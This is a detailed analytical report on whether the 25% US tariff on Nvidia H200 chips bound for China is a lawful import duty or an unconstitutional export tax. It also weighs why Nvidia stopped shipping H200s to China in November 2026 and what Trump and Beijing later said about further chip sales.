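The Constitution's Export Clause (Article I, section 9, clause 5) provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any ..." Southern delegates insisted on it in 1787 because their states depended on exporting crops such as tobacco and rice, and they feared that a northern majority in Congress would tax those exports. Congress may restrict or ban exports, but it may not tax them or let the president tax them.

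The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its licensing powers, contains a narrower ban. Under 50 U.S.C. 4815(c), "no fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application.

Critics of the H200 sales also repeated a complaint made about the H20 deal, that the government was putting a price on national security. In December 2025 a group of senators accused the Commerce Department of favouring the chief executives who were best at "wooing President Trump" (Office of Sen. Wyden, *Wyden, Colleagues Press Lutnick on Administration's Decision*, 2025). The next month, House members wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick that the charge was "likely illegal" (Office of Rep. Amo, 2026). The arrangement is not bribery, because the money goes to the Treasury and not to an official. The complaint's main legal basis is the ban on licence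 fees, which removes any financial reason to approve a licence.

### From a share of revenue to a tariff

The 15% charge on H20 sales, announced in August 2025, had no obvious legal basis. Thea Kendler, a former senior export-control official, called the authority for it "murky" in Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said it was "at best, questionable" whether the deal could survive in court.

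Nvidia's general counsel, Timothy Teter, agreed with the critics. He testified under oath to two House committees on 2 December 2026 that he had told the administration Nvidia would not pay because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing" (Gooding, 2026, *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*). He cited both the fee ban and the Export Clause. Nvidia shipped few H20s under the deal and "didn't pay any 15 percent" on them.

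Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said after the interview that the administration had devised the 25% tariff once Teter objected to a direct payment (The Intellectualist, 2026, *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales*). "They were trying to do something illegal," he said (Shilov, 2026, *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*). That may fairly describe the 15% deal, but it doesn't settle whether the tariff is lawful. Governments often change a plan when lawyers object, and the new plan may be lawful.

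The tariff fixed the most obvious legal problem, because Section 232 gives the president power over imports. Formally, the importer pays for bringing chips into the country and BIS charges nothing for the licence. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026), the administration's main public defence of the charge, presents the tariff as a response to the security risks of importing semiconductors.

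But by bringing the H200s into the United States to tax them as imports, the government made it much easier for challengers to argue that it was taxing exports. Vivian Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, points out that the H20s came from Taiwan, so the government could argue that nobody had exported them "from any State". Some cases suggest that the Export Clause covers only goods leaving American soil, though the Supreme Court has never squarely decided this. The H200s do leave American soil, because the BIS rule required laboratory tests in the United States.

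### What the Supreme Court decided in 1996 and 1998

In *United States v. IBM* (1996), the Supreme Court considered a 4% federal tax on premiums paid to foreign insurers. IBM had paid the tax on insurance for goods it was shipping to its subsidiaries abroad, and it sought a refund. The government defended the tax by arguing that it applied equally to insurance on goods that stayed in the United States. The Court ruled for IBM, 6 to 2, holding that even a tax that does not single out exports is unconstitutional when it falls on goods on their way out of the country. It treated a tax on insuring those goods as a tax on the goods themselves.

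*United States v. U.S. Shoe* (1998) concerned a charge of 0.125% on the value of cargo passing through American ports, collected to fund dredging and other harbour work. The government called it a user fee (a payment for a service), which the Export Clause allows. The Court unanimously disagreed, because the value of a cargo does not reliably reflect how much a ship uses a harbour. A ship carrying $10 million of electronics would pay ten times as much as an identical ship carrying $1 million of gravel, though both need the same depth of water. The ruling ended the charge on exports but left it in place for imports.

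| Charge | Rate | Also fell on goods staying in the US? | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insurance tax (*IBM*) | 4% of the premium | Yes | Unconstitutional for exports |
| Harbour charge (*U.S. Shoe*) | 0.125% of cargo value | Yes | Unconstitutional for exports |
| H20 deal | 15% of revenue | No | Nvidia never paid |
| H200 tariff | 25% of declared value | Rarely, if ever | No ruling |

The tariff would almost certainly not qualify as a user fee. Its rate is 200 times that of the harbour charge, and it is also based on the chips' value. A private laboratory, rather than the government, provides the main service, which is testing the chips. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the administration does not appear to have claimed that the tariff is a user fee.

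### Import duty or export tax

The amount an importer owes on an H200 depends on where the chip is going. Suppose two identical H200s, each with a declared value of $30,000, arrive in the United States. One goes to a large data centre in Texas, and the importer owes nothing because the proclamation exempts it. The other goes to a laboratory for testing and then to Shanghai, and the importer owes $7,500.

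The Supreme Court has allowed general taxes that exporters happen to pay, such as a tax on a company's whole income, but not taxes on goods "because of their intended exportation". The proclamation exempts so many domestic uses that the Congressional Research Service could not tell whether any chip staying in the United States would owe the tariff. If none does, the tariff is harder to defend than the charges in *IBM* and *U.S. Shoe*, which also applied to other goods.

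The government's best answer is that an import duty does not become an export tax just because the owner later exports the goods. Trump's 2018 steel tariffs under Section 232 also ruled out drawback, the usual refund of duties on re-exported goods, so a company that imported steel and then exported it still paid the duty. Defenders can add that the tariff would not apply to a chip made in the United States and exported to China, whereas a tax on exports would.

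The timing of the tariff may also matter. In 1923 the Supreme Court decided that baseballs and bats bound for Venezuela became exports under the clause once the seller delivered them to the carrier taking them abroad. The H200 tariff falls due earlier, when the chips enter the United States, so a court that applied the 1923 rule strictly might find that exportation had not yet begun.

These answers are weaker for the H200 than they would be for steel. The steel tariffs also hit steel that stayed in the country, and importers had ordinary commercial reasons to bring it in. The H200s bound for China would have gone there directly from Taiwan if BIS had not required them to pass through the United States. The exemption for American-made chips makes little difference, because TSMC makes Nvidia's H200s in Taiwan. A judge who looked at how the tariff works in practice would probably see a single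 shipment from Taiwan to China that is taxed on the way. But *IBM* and *U.S. Shoe* did not involve foreign goods passing through the country, so a court would have to extend them to strike the tariff down.

### Section 232 and the 2026 tariff ruling

Even if the tariff is not an export tax, Section 232 might not authorise it, which would make it unlawful. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that the statute's phrase "adjust the imports" includes charging importers money. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It said that this Act does not authorise tariffs, and contrasted it with Section 232, which does.

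The ruling therefore helps the H200 tariff but would make another deal like the one for the H20 harder to defend. Days later, a lawyer for the US Chamber of Commerce, which is challenging a $100,000 fee on skilled-worker visas, argued that the Court had found the power to regulate does not include the power to tax (Bloomberg Government, *Tariff Ruling Undermines $100,000 Trump H-1B Fee, Chamber Says*, 2026). By the same reasoning, the power to license chip exports would not include the power to take a share of the proceeds.

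It is still doubtful that the H200 tariff adjusts imports in the sense Congress meant. A tariff normally makes people import less, but chips for China enter the country only because BIS requires it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the administration might be "adjusting imports to impose tariffs" rather than imposing tariffs to adjust imports. The Commerce Department had found that the United States depends too much on foreign chips, and taxing chips that leave for China does not directly reduce that dependence. The timing also raises doubts, because Trump announced the 25% charge two weeks before the Commerce Secretary sent him the report that supposedly justifies it, although the investigation had been running since April 2025.

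Defenders say the tariff gives companies a reason to make chips for export in American factories. Courts have also tended to defer to presidents on Section 232. In 2021 a federal appeals court upheld Trump's decision to double the steel tariff on Turkey alone. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to defer less to the government's reading of statutes. An opponent would still rather argue from the Export Clause, because deference on Section 232 cannot authorise a tax that the Constitution forbids.

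### Whether the tariff is a licence fee

The scope of the fee ban depends on the words "in connection with". Read narrowly, they cover only what an applicant pays to have BIS handle an application. The H200 tariff would fall outside that reading. Nvidia could apply for and receive a licence without paying anything if it shipped no chips. Customs collects the tariff under another law, and BIS receives none of the money.

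Read broadly, the words cover any payment the government demands for a licence. Trump described the arrangement in much those terms, saying "We're allowing them to do it" but "the United States is getting 25 percent of the chips" by value. Dong, who works for a legal advocacy group, calls the separation between licence and tariff "formal, not functional". Teter's testimony supports the same reading. Gooding reports that Teter recalled Trump asking what would happen "if I slap an additional fee" of 5%, 10%, 15% or 25% on the sales.

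No court appears to have interpreted the fee ban, so a judge could adopt either reading. The broad one fits the ban's purpose better, since an administration that may not charge for licences should not be able to get the same money by having customs collect it. But opponents would also have to overcome a rule that shields most BIS decisions from ordinary court review. Dong argues that an exception applies when an agency breaks a clear and specific prohibition, but that argument is weaker if a judge finds the ban unclear.

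### Who could sue

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the challenged action caused and that a ruling could remedy. The company that paid the tariff clearly has standing. But by suing, Nvidia and AMD would have risked their licences to save 25%, and the government could have refused to let them sell.

Dong argues that many others could sue, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies, American chip buyers and AI developers such as Anthropic. She reasons that the licences harmed them and that Trump would not have granted the licences without the money. Such a suit would be harder than she suggests. If Anthropic sued because H200s help its Chinese competitors, and the court struck down only the tariff, those competitors could buy the same chips more cheaply. Anthropic would have to show that striking down the tariff would also invalidate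 the licences, and the January BIS rule does not mention the tariff.

People whom the charge itself harmed have a simpler case. Chinese buyers who paid higher prices could ask a court to remove it, but they are unlikely to pick a fight with Washington over chips they want. States that tax Nvidia's profits are more plausible plaintiffs. California taxes corporate income at 8.84%, counting only the share of a company's sales made in the state. If Nvidia absorbed the whole $600 million that the tariff could have cost it in the quarter to October, and made a tenth of its sales in California, the state would lose

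8.84% × $600 million × 10% ≈ $5.3 million.

Courts usually want a state to point to a specific lost tax, however, and might dismiss this as a side effect of federal policy. Still, 24 states sued over another set of Trump's tariffs after the February ruling, according to FreightWaves' *24 states, Nintendo sue Trump over tariffs as refund fight grows*.

Two Nvidia shareholders filed the only lawsuit known to concern the chip payments directly. They sued the company in Delaware on 14 January 2026, the day Trump signed the proclamation, according to *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China* (Montgomery, 2026). They argued that the fee ban made the payments unlawful, but they asked for company records, not an order to stop the tariff.

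Congress may find out more before any court does. On 12 November Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the two committees that write tax law, opened an investigation into what they called an "unconstitutional export tax". In a letter, they told Lutnick to preserve his department's records on the Section 232 investigation and on Nvidia's licences (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). Those records could show whether officials chose the tariff to protect American chip supply or to collect Trump's 25%. According to a December letter to Huang from the Senate Finance Committee (2026), Wyden is due to chair the committee in the next Congress, which will give him much more power to demand answers.

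Before the halt, Nvidia could have lost its China licences by suing, but it has now stopped using them. Importers generally have two years to bring this kind of challenge in the Court of International Trade, so if Nvidia was the importer, it would have until August 2028 to seek a refund of tariffs it paid in August 2026. It would still be suing an administration that controls its other export licences, and it might wait a long time for the money. International Trade Insights' *Court of International Trade (CIT)* (2026) reports that in October, eight months after the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs, importers were still fighting the government's appeal against an order to refund them all.

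## Why Nvidia stopped

Kress gave no reason for halting H200 shipments to China on the 17 November call, and Nvidia does not appear to have given one since. The best-supported explanation is that Beijing was admitting so few chips that Nvidia had little left to deliver. Nvidia may also have wanted to avoid more trouble with Washington, and its directors may have wanted less exposure to China after Huang resigned.

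The timing of the announcement is weak evidence of why Nvidia stopped. The halt became public five days after the resignation and a day after the new US rule on remote access, but this was on Nvidia's first scheduled call with investors since August, and the company would have had little reason to announce the end of such a small business earlier. The date of the last shipment would be much better evidence, but Nvidia has not disclosed it. The table shows what to expect under each explanation.

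| Explanation | Likely date of the last shipment | What Nvidia would probably say |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing would not admit more chips | When buyers had used up their import allowances, perhaps in October | Customers cannot import the chips |
| New US rules prevented the sales | Just before 19 November, when the rule took effect | The company has lost its licences or cannot use them |
| The board wanted less exposure to China | Between 8 November, when the inquiry into Huang began, and 17 November | The company is reviewing its compliance or security policy |

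Kress said none of these things. Reuters quotes her as saying "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China", which would be true in all three cases.

### Chips that Beijing would not admit

Beijing had eased its restrictions in July, and Nvidia then had its best quarter under the 25% arrangement. Reports of the halt do not mention any new tightening in the autumn. If Beijing caused the halt, the approved buyers had probably imported all the chips it would allow.

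The deliveries fit this explanation. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by late August, and by November several large internet companies had obtained about that many. These companies differ in size and computing needs, so the similar numbers suggest that each had an allowance. The evidence is not conclusive. Beijing was considering a total of just under 200,000 chips in July, and Nvidia had sold at most 122,000 by late October, so some of the allowance may have been unused.

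The tariff also made further shipments risky, because the importer could not recover it if China rejected the chips. With hundreds of thousands of H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, even a company that badly wanted to stay in the Chinese market might have stopped sending more.

Kress did not blame Beijing, which is a little odd, since doing so would have made clear that Nvidia had not chosen to leave. In February the company had said publicly that it did not know whether China would admit the chips. But Nvidia still sells other products in China and has little to gain by criticising its government.

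### Pressure from Washington

The new US rule did not require Nvidia to stop. It restricted chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies, left in place the January policy on H200s bound for China itself, and took effect two days after Kress said shipments had ended. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China* (2026) connects the halt to tighter export curbs in its headline, but notes that Kress did not elaborate on the reasons. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) describes the legal position better.

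The government could have restricted the sales through a private notice, as it did with the H20 in April 2025, and that would fit what Kress said. But Nvidia told investors about the H20 requirement within a week, and it would have had the same reason to disclose a new one. Days after the call, Treasury Secretary Bessent also said that older chips bound for China needed no further restrictions, which would be strange if the government had just stopped the sales.

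Political pressure is a more plausible reason for the halt than a legal order. In the week before the call, senior Democrats opened an investigation into the 25% charge, and Bessent publicly criticised the Commerce Department's handling of Megaspeed, the Nvidia partner suspected of diverting chips to China. Technopolis News concludes that Nvidia would rather take "a multibillion-dollar hit than keep testing Washington's patience" on China.

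Nvidia had much more to lose than its H200 sales. According to critics cited by Technopolis News, as much as 20% of its revenue comes from demand linked to China, including demand from data centres in other countries. For the latest quarter, that would be

20% × $115.8 billion ≈ $23 billion,

or nearly ten times the licensed Hopper sales. Ending those sales might therefore have seemed a cheap way to improve relations with officials who could restrict the rest. But there is no direct evidence that Nvidia's managers reasoned this way, and a company hoping for credit in Washington would normally say that it had stopped for the sake of national security.

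### A more cautious board

On 17 November, the day of the call, Nvidia did not cite national security as a reason for the halt, but it did announce a permanent board committee to oversee its national security policies, its compliance with export controls and the risks of its global trade. Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs the committee, and the other members are Stephen Neal and John Dabiri. It will meet at least once a quarter and hire outside experts in law, security and trade compliance.

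Nvidia's national security and trade compliance teams now report directly to the committee, as well as to the chief executive on daily operations. They can therefore take a concern to the directors without relying on the chief executive to pass it on. This could matter more now that Huang is back, because the directors are investigating him and he strongly favours selling to China.

Harvey Jones, the board's new chair, said in the announcement that advanced chips and AI created "unprecedented challenges for national security". He promised to work with the government on a framework that would protect security while supporting innovation. The announcement does not mention China, the H200 or the halt.

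Jones came closer to explaining the halt in remarks quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story. He said the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". This suggests that the directors saw security as a commercial problem as well as a legal one. But it does not show that they ordered the halt, and the phrase could equally describe Beijing's restrictions or Washington's.

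The directors also had a practical reason to pause the sales. To get a licence, Nvidia had to certify facts about its Chinese buyers, including who would use the chips remotely. A board investigating possible export violations might well hesitate to let the company make more such certifications. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* also places the halt in the context of the closer scrutiny of Nvidia's China sales that followed the revelations about Huang.

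The November forecast is weaker evidence of caution. Nvidia had already excluded Chinese data-centre sales from its August guidance, when Huang was firmly in charge, so excluding them again was not a change of policy. If the last H200s shipped before 8 November, neither the inquiry nor the resignation can explain why shipments ended.

If Nvidia resumes shipments after Huang's return while Beijing's limits and the US rules stay the same, his absence probably contributed to the halt. If it does not resume them, the reason will be less clear, because the new committee might be holding him back or Beijing might still be refusing the chips.

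### Demand for newer chips

Nvidia could also afford to stop. Its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That $111 billion increase is about 46 times the quarter's licensed sales to China. Managers trying to secure that much supply for newer products had good reason not to spend much time on a shrinking Chinese business.

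The January rule's condition on factory capacity may have added to the difficulty, because it would have become harder to meet as orders for Vera Rubin grew. But a capacity shortage cannot explain why Nvidia would stop selling H200s it had already made. It better explains why the company made no public effort to save the sales.

### What AMD's licences show

AMD was subject to the same BIS rule as Nvidia but had no similar scandal, so comparing the two can help explain why Nvidia stopped. If AMD kept shipping its MI325X to China after Nvidia stopped, the cause was probably specific to Nvidia. If AMD could not sell its chips there either, Beijing or Washington is more likely to be responsible.

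AMD had licences, apparently for roughly 300,000 MI325X chips. Neither AMD nor Nvidia had delivered its approved chips by May. The licensing records that EconoTimes describes end that month, so they don't show whether AMD has shipped any since.

AMD's strategy suggests it did not expect to sell many data-centre chips in China. On 17 September, DIGITIMES's *AMD pivots to China developer ecosystems as Nvidia retreats* (2026) reported that the company was concentrating there on AI for personal computers and other devices, and on partnerships with developers and universities. This is some evidence that the same obstacle affected both AMD and Nvidia. But it could also mean that Chinese customers did not want AMD's chips, since the MI325X does not run Nvidia's CUDA software.

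The comparison with AMD does little to settle the question, because AMD is not known to have had large MI325X sales to China in any quarter and so may have had nothing to halt.

### Whether Nvidia abandoned China

Kress said that H200 shipments to China had already stopped, and she did not call this a choice. Technopolis News went further, writing that Nvidia "will stop selling" the chip there, was choosing to "walk away" and had ended a tariff loophole. The loophole remained, because the January rule and the tariff were still in force. Nvidia had stopped using the arrangement, which only the government could end.

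Since 2022, US controls have taken away most of Nvidia's business in China. Two months before the call, DIGITIMES described the company as gradually retreating from the country's market for high-end AI chips, which is fair for the period as a whole but does not fit the autumn of 2026 well. The article appeared in the middle of the quarter in which Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there.

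CBS News wrote more carefully in its headline that Nvidia would stop selling "some" chips. Neither the halt nor the forecast covered Nvidia's gaming chips or networking equipment. Reuters wrote that the halt raised doubts about the future of the licensing agreement. The evidence supports little more than that, because Kress did not say whether the halt was permanent.

### The missing quarterly report

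Nvidia could answer several of these questions in its quarterly report, or 10-Q, but had not filed it in the first week of December. Kress had another chance to discuss the halt at a UBS conference on 1 December, and Inquisitr quotes her remarks there on the report's progress. In a notice filed on 4 December, Nvidia explained why the report was late but gave no reason for stopping the shipments.

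*Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) reports that the failures behind the delay included staff not passing internal hotline complaints up to the right people. The assurances that Nvidia withdrew cover the year that ended in January 2026 and the two quarters that followed. *Nvidia misses SEC filing deadline* (Combs, 2026) adds that Huang's testimony to Congress contributed to the decision to ask for more time.

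Nvidia's review of controlled shipments in Taiwan may be more relevant to the halt, because H200s for China began their journey there. A company unsure whether past shipments had followed US rules would have a good reason to hold back new ones, especially since the notice lists fines as a possible penalty for violations. But Nvidia has not said whether the shipments under review include H200s for China, or when the review began. Taiwanese companies also buy Nvidia's chips to build servers for customers worldwide, and customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for $30.3 billion of its revenue in the quarter.

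When Nvidia lost its H20 sales in 2025, it disclosed in its filings the new licence requirement, the government's stated reason for it and the cost of the unsold stock. A similar account of the H200 would make it much easier to choose between the explanations. If Nvidia attributed a loss on stock to Chinese import limits, the Chinese government would be the likely cause of the halt. If it reported that BIS had suspended its licences, the US government would be the cause. If it still had valid licences and customers who could import the chips, it probably chose to stop.

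### The H200s in Hong Kong

It is unclear what has happened to the roughly 600,000 H200s that were reportedly in Hong Kong in early November. If approved buyers already own them, Beijing could let them into mainland China despite the halt, because Nvidia would not need to ship anything more. Chinese companies would then receive nearly seven times as many H200s as Nvidia sold them in its best quarter.

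The buyers could also use the chips in Hong Kong, as Chinese regulators have allowed, but the city's shortage of electricity would limit how many. At up to 700 watts each, the chips alone would need

600,000 × 700 watts = 420 megawatts,

which is about one and a half times the estimated capacity of Huawei's large data centre at Horinger.

If Nvidia still owns the chips, it could try to sell them elsewhere. This would be easier than it was with the H20, which Nvidia designed for China, because companies around the world use the H200. The chips would still be worth something, although Nvidia might need new licences for some destinations and whoever paid the tariff would not get it back.

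Nvidia's accounts suggest that it had not written off a stockpile of this size by 25 October. It earns a gross profit of about 75% on its products, so an H200 priced at $27,000 might cost it about $6,800 to make. Writing off 600,000 of them would cost

600,000 × $6,800 ≈ $4.1 billion,

enough to reduce the quarter's gross margin by about 3.5 percentage points. Nvidia reported a fall of only 0.2 points, from 75.0% to 74.8%. The company may not own the chips, may expect to sell them, or may have far fewer than 600,000 in Hong Kong.

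Nvidia could still record a loss on the stored chips in the current quarter. It has forecast a gross margin of 71% to 72%, according to secwatch.observer, which means $3.6 billion to $4.9 billion less gross profit than it would earn at the previous quarter's margin. That is close to the estimated cost of the stored chips, but this may well be a coincidence, because new products often cost more to make at first and Nvidia is expanding production of Vera Rubin in the same quarter.

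## What Trump and Beijing said about further sales

Three days after Nvidia announced the halt, Trump said he wanted China to get only older American chips and did not mind if it got none. Over the next two weeks he said that China should not have Blackwell chips, but also that it might buy them once they were outdated. Beijing threatened countermeasures against the new US limits on chips abroad, but did not say whether it wanted more H200s. None of these statements changed the January rule, so licensed sales were still legal in early December.

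### Warnings before the summit

China warned the United States about chip controls before the rule on remote access came out. Euronews' *China warns US over chip curbs* (2026) reported on 13 November that the dispute threatened to overshadow a meeting between Trump and Xi expected the following week. Huang had resigned the day before, and members of Congress were pressing for tougher limits on sales to China.

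Trump left for Asia on 16 November, the same day his administration made the remote access rule public. He cautioned against an aggressive stance that could "insult China", according to *Trump says he "would not mind" Jensen Huang returning as NVIDIA CEO* (2026).

China's commerce ministry responded on 17 November that if the United States persisted, China would "take countermeasures" to protect its sovereignty, security and development interests. It also asked for talks, according to Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026). The ministry argued that the new limits went against agreements between the two leaders and put the world's chip supply at risk.

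The United States persisted, and the rule took effect two days later. Beijing does not appear to have announced a specific countermeasure by early December. Refusing American AI chips would have achieved little, because Beijing was already keeping most of them out. It had stronger options, such as controls on rare earths, a group of metals that many electronics manufacturers need. It had tightened those controls in October 2025 in response to earlier US export rules, then suspended them as part of a trade truce. The truce is due to end in January 2027, which gave both governments a reason to avoid a new fight in November.

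### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Most of what is publicly known about their discussion of Nvidia comes from Trump, who talked more about Huang than about exports. He said later that he had spoken to Xi "at length about Jensen", and that Xi knew little about Huang except that he was brilliant.

Trump had been more specific after meeting Xi in South Korea a year earlier. He said they had discussed semiconductors and that China would talk to Nvidia about "taking chips", but added, "We're not talking about the Blackwell", according to Evertiq's *Trump-Xi meeting leaves Nvidia Blackwell chips off the table* (2025).

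At a press conference on 20 November 2026, a reporter asked Trump whether he was considering easing the export bans on chips after seeing Xi. "We're talking about a very comprehensive deal with China," he replied, without giving details. His answer suggests that chips could be part of the deal, but he may have been changing the subject.

Trump later said more directly, "We want only older chips, and we don't mind if none go," according to AsiaOne's *Trump says only older chips should be sold to China* (2026). His reason was that the Chinese would otherwise "make them themselves".

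That is a short version of Huang's argument for selling, and it is hard to reconcile with Trump not minding if no chips go to China. If refusing to sell pushes China to build up its own chip industry, Trump should prefer some sales to none. He may think either outcome is acceptable, since sales bring in money and no sales would leave China with less computing power. The remark gave Nvidia little reason to think he would press the company to resume shipments or Beijing to let more chips in.

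### The foreign ministry's reply

On 23 November Reuters asked Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, about Trump's remarks and whether China was discussing purchases of older chips. Guo neither confirmed nor denied talks between the two governments, saying only that China had already stated its position on US export controls, according to Newtalk's *川普稱只想賣給中國「落後晶片」* (2026).

Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, took this as an attempt to avoid a conflict with Washington. That may be right, but spokesmen often refer reporters to an earlier position, and the commerce ministry had been openly threatening only six days before.

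The answer also kept Beijing's options open. Confirming the talks would have given Chinese chipmakers reason to fear more foreign competition, while denying them would have given companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba less hope of getting more Nvidia chips. Guo could easily have denied talks that did not exist, so the fact that he didn't is slight evidence that some discussion was under way.

### Blackwell now and later

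Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, 11 days after he resigned. CBS News' *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia board and "convinced them"* reports that Trump took credit in a phone interview with CNBC that day. In the transcript, published as *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026), Trump said that Huang had been allowed to sell "the 200s and older", which he called "sort of semi-obsolete". He must have meant the H200, not the B200, because he then said Huang would not be allowed to sell Blackwell.

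Trump also said there was "not even a big market" for the older chips. Sales were small, but Chinese companies had ordered many H200s in 2025, so Beijing's import limits are a better explanation than a lack of interest.

On the same day, Trump said he would not object to Nvidia selling Blackwell chips to China once they were outdated, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп допустил продажу Китаю чипов Blackwell производства Nvidia* (2026). He reasoned that China would have its own version by then, just as it now had its own version of the H200. RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, published the remark in Russian translation, so the exact wording may not be reliable.

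RIA Novosti reported that when a reporter asked Trump on 29 November, US time, whether China should have access to Blackwell, he said no. This is compatible with what he had said six days earlier, since he could oppose sales now and still allow them later. Some coverage presented his answer as a firm refusal.

Trump also told reporters that Nvidia had two better chips coming "fairly soon". EconoTimes' *Trump Says Two Forthcoming Nvidia Chips Will Surpass Blackwell* notes that he did not name the chips or give dates, and that his comments did not establish an official export policy.

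Trump returned to the subject in the Oval Office on 1 December, while Huang was answering questions in Congress. He said that Blackwell would soon be "somewhat obsolete or older" and that Huang would "like to be able to sell to China". He added, "That's a view that some people have." AFP, in a report The Korea Times published as *Trump says Huang statement to Congress sounded 'very truthful'* (2026), took this to mean that Trump was not against such sales. Trump did not say so himself that day, because he was describing what Huang and others wanted. But taken with his earlier remark, his words make AFP's interpretation plausible.

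Other parts of the administration were less encouraging about business with China. On 30 November the administration issued a new warning to American companies that recent moves by Beijing had made it increasingly risky for companies in China to comply with American laws, according to PBS News' *Trump administration issues new warning to U.S. companies about risks in China* (2026). This risk could affect H200 sales, because Nvidia has to obtain information about its Chinese buyers' customers and pass it to US officials.

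### Which chips count as "older"

The News International's *Trump says only older US chips should go to China* (2026) reports that officials have not said what makes a chip "older". The January rule limits chips by processing performance and memory bandwidth, not by age. Age alone could not separate the H200 from the much slower H20, since both are Hopper chips.

Trump could have meant chips up to the H200, only weaker ones such as the H20, or whatever Nvidia's newest generation has replaced. To show how much these differ, the table converts 580,000 chips, roughly the number of H200s that BIS approved, to H100-equivalents using each chip's processing performance. It compares the result with ChinaTalk's estimate that China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents in total.

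| Meaning of "older" | Best chip allowed | Computing power of 580,000 chips | Compared with China's total | Covered by the 25% tariff as written? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker than the H200 | H20 | 87,000 | 3% | No |
| Up to the H200 | H200 | 580,000 | 21% | Yes |
| One generation behind Nvidia's newest | B200 | 1.3 million | 47% | No |

These are amounts that Washington might permit. Beijing could still keep the chips out, as it did with most of the H200s.

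Trump most likely meant the H200 and anything slower. He named "the 200s and older" three days after the press conference, and Bessent said older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions. If so, US policy stays as it is, and Nvidia could resume shipments under any licences still valid.

The evidence that Trump wanted to go back to the H20 is much weaker. It is mainly that he did not mind if no chips went to China, which does not mean he wanted to stop H200 sales. BIS could make the change without a new rule by refusing H200 applications under case-by-case review. The government would then lose its 25%, because the H20 falls outside the tariff's performance ranges. Chinese companies would also have little reason to train models on the H20, which does arithmetic about a fifth as fast as Huawei's 910C, though the H20's memory would still make it useful for running them.

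A limit that rises with each chip generation fits Trump's past behavior. In August 2025, while defending sales of the H20, he called that chip "obsolete", according to Stocktwits' *Trump Suggests Downgraded Nvidia Blackwell Chip for Export*. PC Gamer's *Trump says that nobody 'other than the United States' should have Nvidia's* reports that he said of the most advanced chips that autumn, "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States". A month or so later he approved the H200, and by November 2026 he was calling it "semi-obsolete". He tends to call a chip obsolete when he is willing to sell it, so the label is weak evidence of how useful the chip would be to China.

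To allow B200 sales, BIS would have to raise its limit on processing performance from 21,000 to more than 36,000 and its limit on memory bandwidth from 6.5 to more than 8 terabytes per second. To collect 25% of the sales, Trump would also have to rewrite the tariff proclamation, because the B200 is too fast for the ranges it now covers.

### When Blackwell might qualify

If "outdated" means that Nvidia has released something better, Blackwell is nearly outdated, because Nvidia is already shipping Vera Rubin. Trump approved the H200 about a year after Nvidia began shipping Blackwell in large numbers. The same gap after Vera Rubin would put Blackwell sales to China in late 2027. But he may have meant later chips when he spoke of two new products, which would mean a longer wait.

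The remark that RIA Novosti reported suggests a stricter test, in which China must already have a comparable chip. The H200 would not yet pass that test, because Huawei does not plan to match the H200's processing performance until late 2027. Trump may have been thinking of Huawei's large systems rather than its individual chips. Huawei's Ascend 970, which Epoch AI expects to come close to the B200, is due in late 2028.

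Trump's estimates of the American lead do not settle the date. He told CNBC that he used to hear Blackwell was 10 years ahead, then said it might be "2, 3, 4 years". If the lead were 10 years, Blackwell would be obsolete long before China could match it, so his two tests would give very different dates.

Nvidia could also sell a slower version of Blackwell sooner. Trump raised this possibility in August 2025, and Huang said that month that the company was discussing a new chip for China, according to Kurtenbach (2025), in *‘It’s up to, of course, the United States government’*. To get a B200 under the January rule's limit on processing performance, Nvidia would have to cut its speed by more than

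1 − (21,000 ÷ 36,000) ≈ 42%.

It would also have to cut the memory bandwidth by about a fifth. The result could still be up to a third faster than an H200 at the calculations the score measures. But BIS would first have to change the rule, which covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States in January 2026.

BIS can make such changes quickly. Trump announced the H200 sales on 8 December 2025, and the rule allowing them took effect 38 days later.
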